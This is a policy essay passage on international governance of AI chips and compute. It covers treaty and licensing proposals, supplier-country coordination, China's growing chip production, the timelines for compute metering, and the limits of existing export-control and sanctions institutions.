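Some researchers want governments to control access to chips jointly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises several proposals, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On that model, countries that joined would presumably get access to chips in return for accepting inspections, and countries that stayed out would not get access.

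In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a "pause button" that would prevent anyone from training a model above an agreed amount of computation. Governments would license chips, limit their production, and keep a worldwide register of where they went. The limit on training would apply to American and Chinese developers alike, so nobody would have to decide which of them was dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume that the political will for this exists.

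Both designs assume that the countries that supply chips, today a small group, will act together. American companies design most of the best AI chips, Taiwan makes them, South Korea supplies much of their memory, and the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The US government has partly avoided the need for agreement through its foreign direct product rules, which let it control what a Taiwanese factory may sell. An international regime would instead need the consent of the supplier countries.

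China is becoming a chip supplier too. When Zhipu can run a model on 100,000 Chinese-made chips, the other suppliers can raise a developer's costs but cannot deny it chips. A regime that included China might be able to deny them, but China would be very unlikely to join one meant to hold back its own developers. It might accept a limit that applied equally to American developers.

Time is also short. Ansari reports an estimate that chips with built-in meters for counting computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Chinese factories will probably be making far more AI chips by the end of those five and a half to eight years. Location checks are much closer to ready, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test them for a future agreement. These checks could confirm that a declared data centre still has its chips,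 but could not show what the chips were computing.

Existing institutions are a discouraging precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as one of their inspirations the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. It works by consensus, and its members include Russia but not China or Taiwan. Each member also decides for itself whether to refuse a sale.

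Denying chips to one particular developer would require something closer to the sanctions lists of the United Nations Security Council, which every country has to enforce. The United States and China each have a veto on the Council and could use it to protect their own developers, so such a list would probably contain only firms that neither government wanted to defend.
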